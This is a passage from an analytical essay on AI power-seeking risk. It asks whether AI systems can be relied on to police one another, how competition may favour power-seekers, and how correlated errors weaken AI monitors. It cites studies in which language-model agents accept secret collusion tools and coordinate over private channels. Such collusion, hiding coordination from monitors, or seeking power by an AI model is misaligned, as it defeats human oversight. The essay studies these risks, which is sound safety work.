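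Carlsmith points out two dangers of relying on AI systems to restrain one another. The systems might team up to disempower us, or each might separately stop working for the people it is supposed to obey. The second danger doesn't require them to coordinate, so preventing them from communicating wouldn't remove it.

According to Bales, whether AI systems would team up depends partly on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer them, and whether they can make reliable agreements with each other more easily than with humans. Carlsmith thinks copies of a system might coordinate much better than groups of humans. But copies don't always have the same interests. If two copies of a model are each trying to win the same contract for different employers, at most one can succeed.

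### Whether competition favours power-seekers

Competition might help us by setting AI systems against each other, but it might also favour the ones that seek power. Making a system safe takes time and money. Developers who spend less on safety can spend more on capabilities, so over time the least cautious developers may have the most powerful systems. More careful developers then have to lower their standards or fall behind. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but considers it an open empirical question whether this would happen. Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, yet we don't see them abandoning safety, perhaps because of regulation and the threat of lawsuits. The more responsible developers may also have the most resources.

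The speed at which power-seeking systems gain resources matters as well. Suppose they start with 1% of the world's AI resources. If their resources grow by 50% a year and everyone else's by 40%, they take about 67 years to catch up. If theirs double every year instead, they take about 13. People would have decades to respond in the first case, but in the second they might not have enough time to notice the problem and agree on what to do.

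Competition favours power-seeking only when it helps to win customers, investment or wars. A system that robs its customers, for example, will soon lose them. Competition is more likely to favour systems that gain influence unnoticed or in ways their owners like, and such systems are also harder to correct.

Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment that shows how rivalry can teach AI agents to take objects. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to use boxes to barricade themselves in a room. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp but benefited from keeping it away from the seekers.

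Humans also own many things that an AI system might want to keep from its rivals. But the hiders learned to take the ramp only after the seekers had learned to use it, and OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage this behaviour. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rivalry gives agents a reason to control resources, but it provides little evidence about systems whose developers penalise them for taking what isn't theirs.

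### Whether AI systems fail together

Defence by other AI systems works much better if the defenders don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of attempts to seize power. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attempts get past all three, but if they all miss the same attempts, 10% do, the same as with a single monitor.

Current language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Agreement is substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Some of the agreement between accurate models may be harmless, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and better models may choose them more often. But the result is still evidence against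 the hope that errors will become more independent as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% right. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

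That last number is more encouraging for monitoring than for law, because you could investigate whenever any one of the 15 models raised an alarm, whereas on a legal question you don't know which model to believe. If the models' errors followed the same pattern in monitoring, at least one model would detect nearly every attempt, even though a majority vote would miss many. There would also be more false alarms, and with 15 monitors there might be too many to investigate.

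*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. To check whether this was because the models had already seen some of the answers in training, the study removed the questions where this seemed likely, and the correlation was 0.78. Using models from three different developers therefore gave much less variety than one might expect.

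These are shared mistakes about facts, though, and models that make them may still have different goals. Models have differed a lot in tests of behaviour closer to power-seeking. In the SurvAIval tests, even models from the same developer differed widely. In the incident that AISI reported, a single model took most of the unsanctioned actions. So there is better evidence that AI monitors would miss the same things than that AI systems would all start seeking power together.

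### Whether AI systems would collude

Defenders that notice an attempt also have to be willing to oppose it. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered twelve language models secret tools that would let them collude against the other participants in a competitive game. It described the offer in six ways, some of which stated openly that the tools were unfair. Many models accepted anyway, often while acknowledging the unfairness. Others, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, refused when the offer was called unfair but accepted the same tools when they were described neutrally. When four models with publicly available weights played the game, those with the tools coordinated and rewards became less equal.

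I think the effect of the wording is the most worrying result, because real opportunities to collude rarely come with a warning that they are unfair. But accepting an advantage in a game is very different from helping to disempower humanity, and a model that does the first might well refuse to do the second.

Even without an offer, models may begin to collude if they can communicate privately. *Colosseum* (2026) tests this in tasks where a group of agents is supposed to cooperate. The researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with those from a version where all communication was public. With ordinary instructions, the pair gained some advantage over the rest of the group in about 58% of the models tested. When the researchers prompted the agents to collude, the share rose to about 79%.

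The 58% is weak evidence of collusion, because the researchers counted any advantage above zero. If the secret channel made no difference, about half of the models would still be above zero by chance. The 79% is more convincing, but it shows that models will often collude when someone prompts them to, which is a different worry from models choosing to collude on their own.

The researchers also had other models judge whether the agents were colluding. The judges' scores rose by at least one point for 79% of models when the agents were prompted to collude, but for only 11% when they had ordinary instructions. This could mean that the judges missed a lot of subtle collusion, or that there was little to find. The researchers say it is unclear how agents communicate efficiently without colluding in ways the judges can't detect.

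Both experiments concern collusion against other participants in an artificial task, so neither shows how often AI systems would side with each other against humans. But they are a reason not to assume that a model that behaves well when working alone will also report or refuse a private arrangement.

### Why typical systems still matter

Even if a few power-seeking systems could be enough to cause a catastrophe, a claim about typical systems is still relevant because it can be evidence about how hard it will be to prevent the exceptions. Tarsney uses such a claim as a reason to doubt that training has removed the tendency to seek power from a new system, but is undecided about how hard removing it will be.

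Suppose 50 developers each train a system independently, and each has a 5% chance of giving it the wrong goals. If 80% of wrong goals would lead a system to seek power, each system has a 4% chance of seeking power, and the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only 1% of wrong goals would, each system's chance is 0.05%, and the chance that at least one seeks power is about 2.5%. Developers are equally likely to make a mistake in both cases, but in the first, each mistake is 80 times as likely to produce a system that seeks power.

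The 80% figure is a claim about typical systems among those whose training has gone wrong. Turner's theorems can't establish that figure because they consider all the goals an agent could possibly have and leave out training. A system that was meant to cure cancer but went wrong in training would probably still have a goal related to medicine. To estimate the percentage, we would have to look at the goals that systems acquire when their training fails.

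Whether typical AI systems seek power also affects how far we can rely on other systems to defend us against one that does. If one system tries to seize power because a reckless developer trained it to, that is little evidence about the rest, which may be both willing and able to help us stop it. But it may instead try because capable systems tend to seek power and training often fails to remove the tendency. In that case, the systems we would ask for help may have the same tendency and be waiting for a better opportunity.
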